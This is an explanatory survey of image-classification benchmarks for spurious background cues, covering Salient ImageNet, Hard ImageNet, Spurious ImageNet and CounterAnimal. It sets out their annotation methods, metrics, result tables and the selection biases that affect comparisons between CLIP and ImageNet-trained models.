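Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, developed the selection procedure. They used a ResNet-50, which reduces each picture to 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer. Each number is a feature, and it tends to be high when the picture contains a certain pattern, such as fur or water. The last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class and adds up the products. The class with the highest total is the network's answer. The importance of feature *j* for class *i* is its average contribution to that total:

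$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here *w* is the weight, and the other factor is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class. Suppose a water feature averages 2.0 on the images labeled as snorkels by the network and has a weight of 0.5, while a breathing-tube feature averages 0.5 and has a weight of 1.2. The water feature's importance is 1.0 and the tube feature's is 0.6, so the water feature ranks higher despite its smaller weight. Singla and Feizi selected the five most important features for each class.

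The features came from a network with adversarial training, which means training on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors. This network was chosen because its features are easier to interpret. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five pictures that activated a feature most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the pictures that a program had changed to strengthen the feature. The changed versions help when a heatmap covers several things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the changed picture showed that the feature responded to the wires. For each feature, five workers decided whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious for that class.

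Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000. The workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs core and 630 spurious. In 357 classes at least one feature was spurious, and in fifteen all five were. For dog sleds, the five features responded to dogs, snow and trees. If spurious features were spread randomly over the classes, all five would be spurious in about one class in 31,000 (0.126 to the fifth power). Fifteen in 1,000 is far too many for chance, so these classes probably have something in common.

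The votes could be close. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a feature for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Two workers thought the feature responded to the animal and three thought it responded to the surroundings, so it counts as spurious. In a second study, workers checked whether a feature's heatmaps highlighted the same thing across many more pictures of the class. The heatmaps did so for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The procedure also can't find cues that have no location in the picture. Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples, so it might well miss the cue in bFFHQ.

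A harder problem is deciding what belongs to the object. Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of it. This definition works for skis and snorkels, because snow is clearly not part of a ski. It works less well for a patio, where garden furniture counts as spurious although it is partly how people recognise a paved area as a patio. A space bar is a blank key, and its place below the letter keys is much of what makes it a space bar. Whether a baseball player's uniform is a cue or a core feature is also debatable. Averages over the fifteen classes mix these cases with the clear ones, so results for each class would be easier to interpret.

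### Outlining the objects

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) presents the fifteen classes as a benchmark with 19,097 training images and 750 validation images (50 per class), using ImageNet's own split. Each image has a mask marking the object's pixels. Singla and colleagues had made rough masks for other classes automatically from the heatmaps of core features, but these fifteen classes have no such features, so people had to draw the masks.

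Workers first took an exam in which they outlined one object from each class. They passed if their masks had an IoU of at least 0.65 with the correct ones. This is the overlap score that Yang and colleagues used for tick-boxes, applied to sets of pixels. Two masks of 1,000 pixels each that share 800 cover 1,200 pixels in total, so their IoU is 0.67 and the worker would just pass. Moayeri and colleagues also hid images with known masks among the real work, at a rate of 5% for training images and 10% for validation images. The average score on these was 0.76, and the team had the worst performers' work redone.

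Five workers outlined the object in each validation image, and a pixel counts as part of the object if most of them included it. A few individual masks barely overlapped with the merged result, so the vote corrected some serious mistakes. Accurate masks matter for tests that remove the object, because a mask the same size as the object with an IoU of 0.76 covers about 86% of it and leaves the rest visible. The merged masks are presumably more accurate than this.

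### Taking the object away

The validation photographs contain the same cues as the training photographs, so a classifier that has learned to recognize only the snow will do well on unaltered photographs of skis. The benchmark also has no group of bias-conflicting images to score separately. Moayeri and colleagues therefore measure how the classifier's predictions change when they alter the photograph, and the simplest alteration is to remove the object.

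Hard ImageNet hides the object in one of three ways: painting its pixels grey, painting the whole rectangle around it grey, or covering that rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the picture. If the classifier still gives the original label, the rest of the picture was enough to produce it. The paper tests ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer of about the same size. Both were pretrained on ImageNet and had a new last layer trained for the fifteen classes.

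| Picture | ResNet-50 (%) | DeiT-Small (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.25 | 96.79 |
| Object painted grey | 75.94 | 84.22 |
| Rectangle painted grey | 69.39 | 80.48 |
| Rectangle covered with a neighbouring piece | 67.38 | 81.15 |

When the object is removed, ResNet-50 still gives the original label for at least two thirds of the pictures, and DeiT-Small does so for at least four fifths. Random guessing among the fifteen classes would score 6.7%.

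A grey silhouette of a pair of skis still looks like skis. Painting the whole rectangle grey removes the outline and lowers ResNet-50's score by another 6.6 points, though part of that drop may come from covering some of the background too. Grey patches also make the pictures unlike anything in the training set. This could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the missing object, in which case the scores understate how much it can infer from the background. Spurious ImageNet, a later benchmark, avoids both problems by using real photographs that contain the cue but not the object.

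A high score with the object masked shows that the background is sufficient for the answer, but the classifier may still use the object when it is visible. The classifier has to choose one of fifteen labels, and a person who saw a team of dogs in the snow with a grey patch behind them would choose "dog sled" too. A network that can recognise a snorkel by either the tube or the water would score as well on this test as one that relies entirely on the water, but only the first would recognise a snorkel on a table.

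The evidence is stronger when the model has more labels available. Without the new last layer, DeiT-Small chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include several breeds of sled dog. It still gave the original label more than half the time after each kind of removal. That was several times the rate for RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten familiar classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, which Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had outlined in a similar way in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. Both sets come from ImageNet, so the networks' different behavior on them shows that the choice of classes matters.

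The same idea works for models that take both images and text. These models split an image into pieces called visual tokens, and researchers can drop the tokens that show the object. *SpurLens* reports that spurious cues still affect the answers when those tokens are dropped. It also finds the effect in the part of the model that processes images, so the text part isn't the only source.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

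The second test, which comes from the RIVAL10 study, leaves the object in place and adds random noise to part of the image. Moayeri and colleagues added the noise either to the object or to everything else and measured accuracy both times. If a network doesn't use a region, noise there should lower its accuracy only slightly.

Networks differ in how well they cope with any noise, so the raw accuracies are hard to compare. Write *a*<sub>fg</sub> for the accuracy with noise in the foreground (the object), *a*<sub>bg</sub> for the accuracy with noise in the background, and *ā* for the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

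$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. Suppose a network scores 60% with noise in the object and 80% with noise in the background. The average is 70%, and two accuracies with that average can be at most 60 points apart, at 40% and 100%. The actual gap is 20 points, so the RFS is 0.33. A second network, more robust to noise, might score 94% and 98%. Its gap is only 4 points, but the largest possible gap is 8, so its RFS is 0.5. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object.

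On Hard ImageNet, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an RFS of −0.18 with moderate noise and −0.27 with stronger noise. DeiT-Small scored −0.19 and −0.35. If the average accuracy were 70%, an RFS of −0.18 would mean that noise in the background lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than noise in the object did. Scores on RIVAL10 were much higher.

Object size could explain some of this. The noise has the same strength at every pixel, so a larger region receives more in total. If an object fills 10% of the picture, the background has nine times as many pixels, and the overall magnitude of its noise (the square root of the sum of squares) is three times as large. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same overall magnitude in both regions, which makes the noise much stronger at each pixel of a small object. Scores on Hard ImageNet were still lower than on RIVAL10,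 except for fine-tuned networks with weak noise. Object size biases the two tests in opposite directions, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the datasets on its own.

Comparisons between types of network are less stable. Singla and colleagues tested 42 pretrained networks on all of ImageNet, using a similar measure at one noise level. Transformers scored 0.23 on average and convolutional networks such as ResNet scored 0.41, so they concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features. In the RIVAL10 study, however, transformers' scores rose as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets' scores hardly changed. Which of the two scores higher can therefore depend on the noise level.

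Two RIVAL10 results are relevant to Hard ImageNet. On pictures of ships and birds, where networks used water and branches as cues, background noise often reduced accuracy more than object noise did. Strong background cues therefore occur even in a set of mostly ordinary classes. Adversarial training also made ResNets more sensitive to the background, which is a concern because Hard ImageNet's fifteen classes were selected using an adversarially trained ResNet.

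### Comparing saliency maps with the object

The third test uses Grad-CAM, which produces a saliency map estimating how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. Moayeri and colleagues kept the parts that scored at least half the scale's maximum and calculated their IoU with the object's mask. The average IoU was 18.4% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 20.9% for DeiT-Small, lower than for RIVAL10.

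Object size also affects this score. If a saliency map highlights 20% of the picture, including all of an object that fills 5%, the IoU is 5/20, or 25%. The same map would score 100% for an object that filled exactly the highlighted area. A network that uses the object can therefore still score low if the object is small and the map is coarse.

In the RIVAL10 study, the overlap was similar for all kinds of network, even though their responses to noise differed widely. Saliency maps may therefore miss differences in how much networks depend on the background. They are more useful for identifying the cues. In pictures with low overlap, the maps highlighted the dogs in front of sleds, the hockey stick and ice around a puck, the legs below a miniskirt and the letter keys above a space bar.

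### Small objects near the edge

The masks also suggest that these classes are difficult because their objects are smaller than those in RIVAL10 and further from the centre of the image. A hockey puck is small, a ski is so long and thin that any picture of it contains a lot of background, and a snorkel usually appears with a much larger person and a lot of water.

Standard ImageNet testing makes this worse because it resizes each picture and keeps only the central square. This crop removes at most a quarter of the object in RIVAL10, but in Hard ImageNet it often removes more, and sometimes all of it. A few of the "intact" pictures that the networks classified therefore contain no object, and the networks can get these right only by using the background.

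Size doesn't explain every class, since howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the surroundings in these two classes are very easy to recognise, because the monkeys are usually in dense foliage and the players on a field of green grass and brown dirt.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured how much of the picture the object's bounding box fills and how close the box is to the centre, and averaged both over each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Balance beams had the smallest boxes and volleyballs were the furthest from the centre, which agrees with the masks in Hard ImageNet. Fatima and colleagues then removed the objects with an inpainting program, which fills the hole with plausible background instead of grey. After this, a network was more likely to still give the original label for classes with small, off-centre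 objects, but the correlation was weak.

A correlation between classes can't show whether size is the cause, because pucks and patios differ in many other ways. So Fatima and colleagues built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to vary size, position and background separately. They cut out the rectangle around each object and resized it to 56, 84 or 112 pixels a side. They then pasted it in the centre or top right corner of an inpainted background of 224 × 224 pixels, taken from the same picture or from a picture of another class. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network that scores 85.86% on the ordinary ImageNet validation set.

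| Object size | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 59.62 | 50.14 | 20.15 | 14.98 |
| 84 × 84 | 74.42 | 70.05 | 50.81 | 46.47 |
| 112 × 112 | 79.82 | 76.54 | 67.43 | 60.92 |

Smaller objects also have less detail, and anybody would struggle to identify the breed of a dog 56 pixels wide. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem because the object is the same size. For a central object, the wrong background causes a drop of 12 points at the largest size, 24 at the middle size and 39 at the smallest, so the background clearly matters more when the object is small. Position has a weaker effect. When the object is on its own background, moving it to the corner causes a drop of 9 points at the smallest size and 3 at the largest.

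Fatima and colleagues also made a harder version with ten classes (nine dog breeds and the box turtle), placing the objects on backgrounds from classes that a network could recognise without the object. These background classes included canoes, bobsleds and two classes from Hard ImageNet, snorkels and volleyballs. ConvNeXt-Base recognised 8.2% of the smallest objects in the centre and 1.0% of those in the corner, compared with 57.4% and 38.6% on the objects' own backgrounds.

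The selection of backgrounds partly supports the way Hard ImageNet chose its classes, since a different network and a different method led to two of the same classes. But most of the other backgrounds came from classes outside the fifteen, so other ImageNet classes evidently have strong spurious cues too. Hard ImageNet would have excluded a class with four spurious features and one weak core feature.

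In the pasted pictures, the rectangle includes a strip of the object's original surroundings. If a picture contains several objects and the annotators missed one, it stays in the background. A rectangle from a beach also stands out more in a forest than on its own beach, so part of the drop in accuracy when the background changes may come from the visible edges confusing the model.

### Sorting photographs by the strength of the cue

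Grey patches, noise and pasted rectangles all create pictures that no camera would take. Wang and colleagues avoid this by sorting the existing photographs. Let *S(c)* be the features that workers judged spurious for class *c*, and let *r<sub>i</sub>(x)* be the value of feature *i* for picture *x*. The spuriosity of the picture is

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

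where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the class. The division puts all the features on the same scale, so that none dominates just because its values are larger. Otters in rippling water end up at one end of the ranking and otters on land at the other. Hard ImageNet includes a similar ranking of its training images. Among its snorkels, those with people and water rank high, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies the low-ranked ones less accurately.

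Wang and colleagues took the 357 ImageNet classes with at least one spurious feature and compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked validation images of each. All 89 networks did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The gap varied more between classes than between networks, and different networks often had large gaps on the same classes. The average correlation between the gaps of two networks was 0.69.

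This correlation helps answer the objection that the Hard ImageNet classes were selected using a single network. Its square is 0.48, so one network's class gaps explain about half of the variation in another's. Classes that mislead the adversarially trained ResNet are therefore likely to mislead other networks. The tests on Hard ImageNet itself give more direct evidence, because the ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small they evaluated were not used to select the classes.

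Sorting photographs doesn't isolate the cue's effect, however. As with the cow on the beach, other things may vary along with the cue, and they can make a picture easier or harder to classify. Photographs of lighters that don't show a flame in the dark rank low, for example, but Wang and colleagues note that the lighter is much easier to see in them. The gap for a single class is also imprecise, because with only ten pictures at each end, one picture changes it by ten points.

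In 15.7% of the classes, networks did worse when the cue was strong. The largest drop was for the car wheel, where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked images. These tend to show whole cars, and the networks' answers included types of car, which would be hard to call mistakes. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the high-ranked validation images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones, so one label is not enough for most of the high-ranked images. A cue can also support a competing class, because 63.8% of the features that are spurious for one class are core for another. For example, mountains are a spurious cue for skis and a core feature of volcanoes.

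The rankings and the noise tests give conflicting results for CLIP. Singla and colleagues found that transformer versions of CLIP, used without training on ImageNet, had the lowest relative sensitivity to core regions of the networks they tested. Yet such models did unusually well on low-ranked photographs given their accuracy on high-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues argue that noise makes pictures too unlike those a model has learned from, and that only some models were trained on noisy pictures. For ordinary photographs, the ranked images are probably the better guide. But the ranking covers only cues that a network learned from ImageNet, and CLIP may have learned different ones from the web. Its class gaps did correlate least with those of other models.

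### What retraining the last layer achieves

Hard ImageNet has training images so that researchers can also use it to test remedies. Moayeri and colleagues tried two, both of which change only the last layer. One is the technique that Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds, which is to retrain the layer on a balanced set of images. For each class they took the 100 images with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest. The other is core risk minimization, or CoRM, by Singla and colleagues. It adds noise to the background in half of the training steps and penalises the network when small changes to the background affect its loss. The results for ResNet-50 were:

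| Training of the last layer | Intact (%) | Object grey (%) | Rectangle grey (%) | Rectangle covered (%) | RFS, moderate noise | Saliency overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.25 | 75.94 | 69.39 | 67.38 | −0.18 | 18.44 |
| CoRM | 92.91 | 76.20 | 69.12 | 68.32 | −0.08 | 20.43 |
| Balanced images | 94.39 | 73.53 | 67.51 | 66.71 | −0.27 | 18.39 |
| Both | 91.31 | 72.59 | 63.64 | 63.90 | −0.23 | 20.35 |

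A remedy should lower the three scores with the object removed and raise the last two columns. Moayeri and colleagues describe improvements on all the measures, but for ResNet-50 each remedy helped on some and not on others. Balanced images lowered the removal scores by 0.7 to 2.4 points but made the RFS worse. CoRM improved the RFS and left the removal scores almost unchanged. Combining the two lowered the removal scores by 3.4 to 5.8 points, but also lowered the score on intact pictures by 2.9 points. The gap between intact pictures and those with only the object greyed out was 18.3 points before the combined remedy and 18.7 after, so the network mostly became a little worse at both.

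Many of these changes are also small for a test of 750 images, where an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

Training the whole network may achieve more. When Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with CoRM on all of ImageNet, accuracy on images with noise added outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the gain may come from learning to ignore noise, which would not help the network recognize a snorkel on a table.

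Fatima and colleagues tried last-layer retraining on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, where the hardest pictures show objects of the two smaller sizes on another class's background. A pretrained ResNet-50 recognised 16.5% of them. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network raised this to 57.6%, though only a fifth of the training images came from outside the easiest groups. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group added another 2.2 points on the hardest pictures but lost 2.4 on the easiest. The average over all groups barely changed, from 65.94% to 65.97%.

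## Spurious ImageNet and CounterAnimal: photographs in which object and usual setting come apart

Hard ImageNet tests whether a network needs the object by covering it with a grey patch. Spurious ImageNet and CounterAnimal use unaltered photographs instead. Spurious ImageNet shows the object's usual setting without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and CounterAnimal shows the object in a different setting, such as a polar bear on grass.

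### Finding cues that can replace the object

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) introduced Spurious ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class. A network that labels every bird feeder "hummingbird" relies on a harmful feature, but ordinary testing won't reveal this if every feeder in the test set appears with a hummingbird. Two classes can also share a spurious feature. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

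The search started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, as it did for Salient ImageNet, where workers judged the five features that contributed most to each class on average. A cue that appears in only some of the training images adds little to an average. Bird feeders, for example, are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird images, and the earlier search missed them. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for differences within each class. They multiplied each of the network's 2,048 feature values by its weight for class *k*, which gives a list ψ<sub>k</sub>(x) for each image. Principal component analysis then finds the directions *v*<sub>l</sub> in which these lists vary most across the class. The network's score for the class becomes a constant plus one contribution from each direction:

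$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l} \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_{j} v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j} v_{lj}\,[\psi_{kj}(x)-\mu_{kj}]\Big)$$

Here *j* runs over the features, and μ<sub>kj</sub> is the average of ψ<sub>kj</sub> over the training images of the class. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, a program altered a plain grey image to make α<sub>l</sub> as large as possible. If a direction captures a harmful cue, the resulting image should show the cue without the object, and the network should still be confident of the class. A researcher looked at the ten most confident results per class, along with the five training images with the highest α<sub>l</sub> and heatmaps of the regions responsible. A direction counted as spurious only if all three kinds of evidence pointed to something other than the object.

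The researcher took about 13 hours to go through all of ImageNet and marked 337 directions. A second person checked these and kept 322, in 233 classes. The Salient ImageNet workers used a looser criterion and marked almost twice as many features, but they found none in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose for their benchmark.

### Collecting the photographs and scoring a network

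For each of 100 cues, one per class, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photographs in Open Images by α<sub>l</sub>. From those that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers assigned to the class, they kept 75 per cue in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object absent, for a total of 7,500 photographs.

The score compares these with ImageNet's own validation images of the class. It is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image of the real object gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen image of the cue:

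$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[p_k(x_i) > p_k(s_j)\right]$$

The *x*<sub>i</sub> are the *n* images with the object, the *s*<sub>j</sub> are the *m* images with only the cue, and a tie counts as half. Each class has 50 validation images and 75 cue images, which gives 3,750 pairs. A network scores 1 if it separates the two sets perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

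The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a network gave every hummingbird a probability of 0.99 and every empty feeder 0.90, its AUC would be 1, although it would classify every empty feeder as a hummingbird. The AUC can also be too low, because the standard crop cuts some objects out of the validation images, as it does in Hard ImageNet.

### Pretraining on more classes helps

Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, did clearly better than those trained on the usual 1,000 classes. These are the average AUCs over the 100 classes:

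| Network | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | not given |

One likely reason is that flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are classes in ImageNet-21k, so the network learns labels for the cues themselves. But flagpoles and bookshops remained difficult even with the extra classes. Further training on the 1,000 classes also brought back some of the dependence on cues.

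Size alone is a poor guide to the value of pretraining data. Networks pretrained on 100 million Flickr images scored between 0.804 and 0.833, and those pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored between 0.850 and 0.872. These were older types of network, which may explain part of the difference. Networks that began as CLIP models trained on two billion captioned web images (LAION-2B) scored between 0.858 and 0.912.

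The CLIP-based networks had all been trained further on ImageNet, which may have taught them its cues. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, which sorted ImageNet photographs by cue strength, CLIP lost much of its advantage on photographs with weak cues once it had a new last layer trained on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP with written class names on cues that included 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP relied on these cues less than classifiers with a trained last layer did, and larger versions of CLIP did better. It had more trouble with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

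The four classifiers that helped to select the photographs are at a disadvantage, because every photograph had to mislead at least two of them. The adversarially trained ResNet-50, which also supplied the ranking, has the lowest score in the comparison, 0.630. Selection explains little of this, since the similar network from Salient ImageNet scored 0.651 without being used in the selection. ConvNeXt-B, another of the four, scored 0.802, almost the same as the larger ConvNeXt-L. The selection may also put all other networks trained only on the 1,000 classes at a disadvantage, which is harder to rule out.

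Neuhaus and colleagues also propose SpuFix, a fix that needs no retraining. It subtracts the contribution α<sub>l</sub> of each known cue from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. SpuFix raised the adversarially trained network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Most other networks gained 0.03 or less in AUC, since the directions came from a different network and had to be matched to theirs.

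Because the object is absent, any prediction of its class must be based on something else in the picture, regardless of lighting or camera angle. But as with the removal tests in Hard ImageNet, a bad score doesn't show that the network would fail to recognize the object in another setting.

### CounterAnimal: the same animal on two backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to test how well models recognize an object outside its usual setting. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they argue that the usual robustness tests make CLIP look more robust than it is. Researchers built most of those tests around ImageNet and the mistakes of networks trained on it. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which contain different correlations and may include the test images, so a fair test would need to use cues that CLIP itself has learned.

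The team downloaded photographs of some ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, taking the latest 300 to 800 for each animal. They removed photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, that showed several kinds of animal, or in which the animal was small or largely hidden. They then labelled each background by hand, using categories such as water, snow, grass, sky and "human", which usually means someone is holding the animal.

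Wang and colleagues then used a CLIP model to choose which backgrounds to compare. The model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, is a fairly small vision transformer that divides each image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. It classified every photograph by selecting one of the 1,000 ImageNet names to complete the phrase "A photo of …". Wang and colleagues kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

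The filter model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures it scored 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. These are averages over the 45 classes, with all 1,000 names as possible answers:

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (filter model) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web images | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
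| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90 | 63.31 | 17.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 88.60 | 80.53 | 8.07 |

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 24.2 points for the smallest model to 10.6 for the largest. More data of the same kind made little difference. A medium-sized CLIP, ViT-B/16, lost 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. Training the same network on a carefully filtered collection of similar size reduced the drop to 14.4.

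CLIP and ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs are much closer on the hard ones than the raw drops suggest. On the hard photographs, the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scores 2.8 points below the ImageNet ResNet-50, and the one trained on DataComp-1B scores 0.6 points below ConvNeXt-B.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), called the groups "common" and "counter", and later work such as *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the hard group as animals on uncommon backgrounds. But the earlier version also assigned the groups by CLIP's accuracy, without counting how common the backgrounds were. Wang and colleagues later checked whether the easy backgrounds were more common. They searched LAION-5B, a much larger collection of web images, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 images that best matched each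 animal. The easy background was more common in 36 of the 44 classes they list and less common in seven, including arctic foxes, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass. Some counts are very small, such as one flamingo in water and none against the sky.

### Whichever model chooses the groups does badly on them

Choosing photographs because a CLIP model fails on them lowers that model's measured accuracy, and probably that of related models. This is partly due to chance. The hard groups contain about 130 photographs on average, so the difference in the filter model's accuracy between two backgrounds has a standard error of nearly six points, and an animal could pass the 5% threshold by luck. Chance can't produce an average drop of 30 points, but it can make the measured drop larger than the real one.

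Wang and colleagues say they intentionally biased the selection towards CLIP, and they leave out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they study the effects of scale. When they repeated the classification with OpenAI's set of 80 phrases in place of "A photo of …", the filter model's drop became smaller. They conclude that the selection had mainly overfitted to the phrase, not to the particular CLIP model. Networks trained on ImageNet still had smaller drops.

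Their main reply is a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, whose groups they chose by the same procedure, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages below are calculated from their scores.

| Models | Average drop, groups chosen by CLIP (points) | Average drop, groups chosen by ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The CLIP filter model | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| Three other CLIP ViT-B/32 models | 23.3 | 19.7 |
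| 17 CLIP models of other types | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| The ResNet-50 filter model | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| 14 other ImageNet models | 13.9 | 21.5 |

The ranking reverses on CounterAnimal-I. For example, ConvNeXt-B beats the DataComp CLIP by 0.6 points on the hard photographs of CounterAnimal but trails it by 2.6 points on those of CounterAnimal-I. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two model families learn different cues and that their procedure can find the cues of either one. But neither dataset can be used to determine which family is more robust, because the family that supplied the filter model performs worse on each dataset.

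The table also weakens the claim that CounterAnimal captures cues specific to CLIP's training data. If it did, CLIP models in general should do worse on it than on CounterAnimal-I. Only the ViT-B/32 models do, including those trained on other data, while two larger CLIP models trained on LAION-400M have nearly equal drops on both sets. This looks more like a weakness of the small ViT-B/32 design. The networks trained on ImageNet seem to share weaknesses with the ResNet-50, perhaps because they all learned from the same images. The two datasets may differ in other ways, so small differences between the columns mean little.

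Wang and colleagues compare the backgrounds chosen for nine animals using two filter models, CLIP and a ResNet-50. The easy background was the same for eight of the animals, and most of the differences were in the hard background. For ostriches, both models did best on bare ground, but CLIP did worst on water and the ResNet-50 on rock. If the easy background is the cue, the two model families appear to have learned much the same cues for these animals.

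Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on how anyone chose the photographs. They put objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, gave each class its usual colour in 80% of the training images, and trained a CLIP model further on these images and their captions. Its accuracy was 95.7% on images with the same correlation but 0.8% when the colours changed. Ordinary training of the same network with labels gave 94.4% and 5.3%, so learning from captions offers little protection against a strong cue. But the CLIP model without this extra training scored about 69% on both sets of images, so a CLIP model doesn't rely on a cue just because one is available.

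### How much of the drop comes from the background?

The two groups of photographs in CounterAnimal can differ in animal size, pose, viewpoint and lighting as well as background. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. A dung beetle on somebody's hand is lit differently from one on the ground, and fingers may cover part of it. The CounterAnimal team limited some of these differences by removing photographs with small or hidden animals. The animal's position in the photograph may also matter, since *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a bias in CLIP models towards the centre of the image.

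Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of background from that of difficulty in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They used a segmentation program, which outlines the objects in a picture, to cut out the animal. They then placed it on grey, enlarged it to fill the picture, and gave the result to CLIP ViT-L/14. The gap between the groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have closed if the background had caused all of it.

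They conclude that the hard photographs are partly just harder to classify. The remaining 8.5 points can't come directly from the background, although the program may also cut out animals less cleanly in the hard group. The 6.5 points that disappeared aren't all due to the background, because cropping and enlarging also reduces differences in size and position. With AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the animal's outline as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but AlphaCLIP still receives the background and can use it.

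Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute a much smaller role to the background. They grouped the patches of each image into regions, hid one region at a time from CLIP ViT-B/16, and measured how much this weakened the match between the image and the predicted name. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

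This probably underestimates the effect of the background, because losing a helpful cue can cause an error unrelated to the new background. Suppose that CLIP can barely distinguish a ptarmigan from a prairie chicken, and that it usually chooses ptarmigan when the background is snow. On grass, it may name the wrong bird based only on the feathers. The method of Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP would have identified the same bird correctly on snow.

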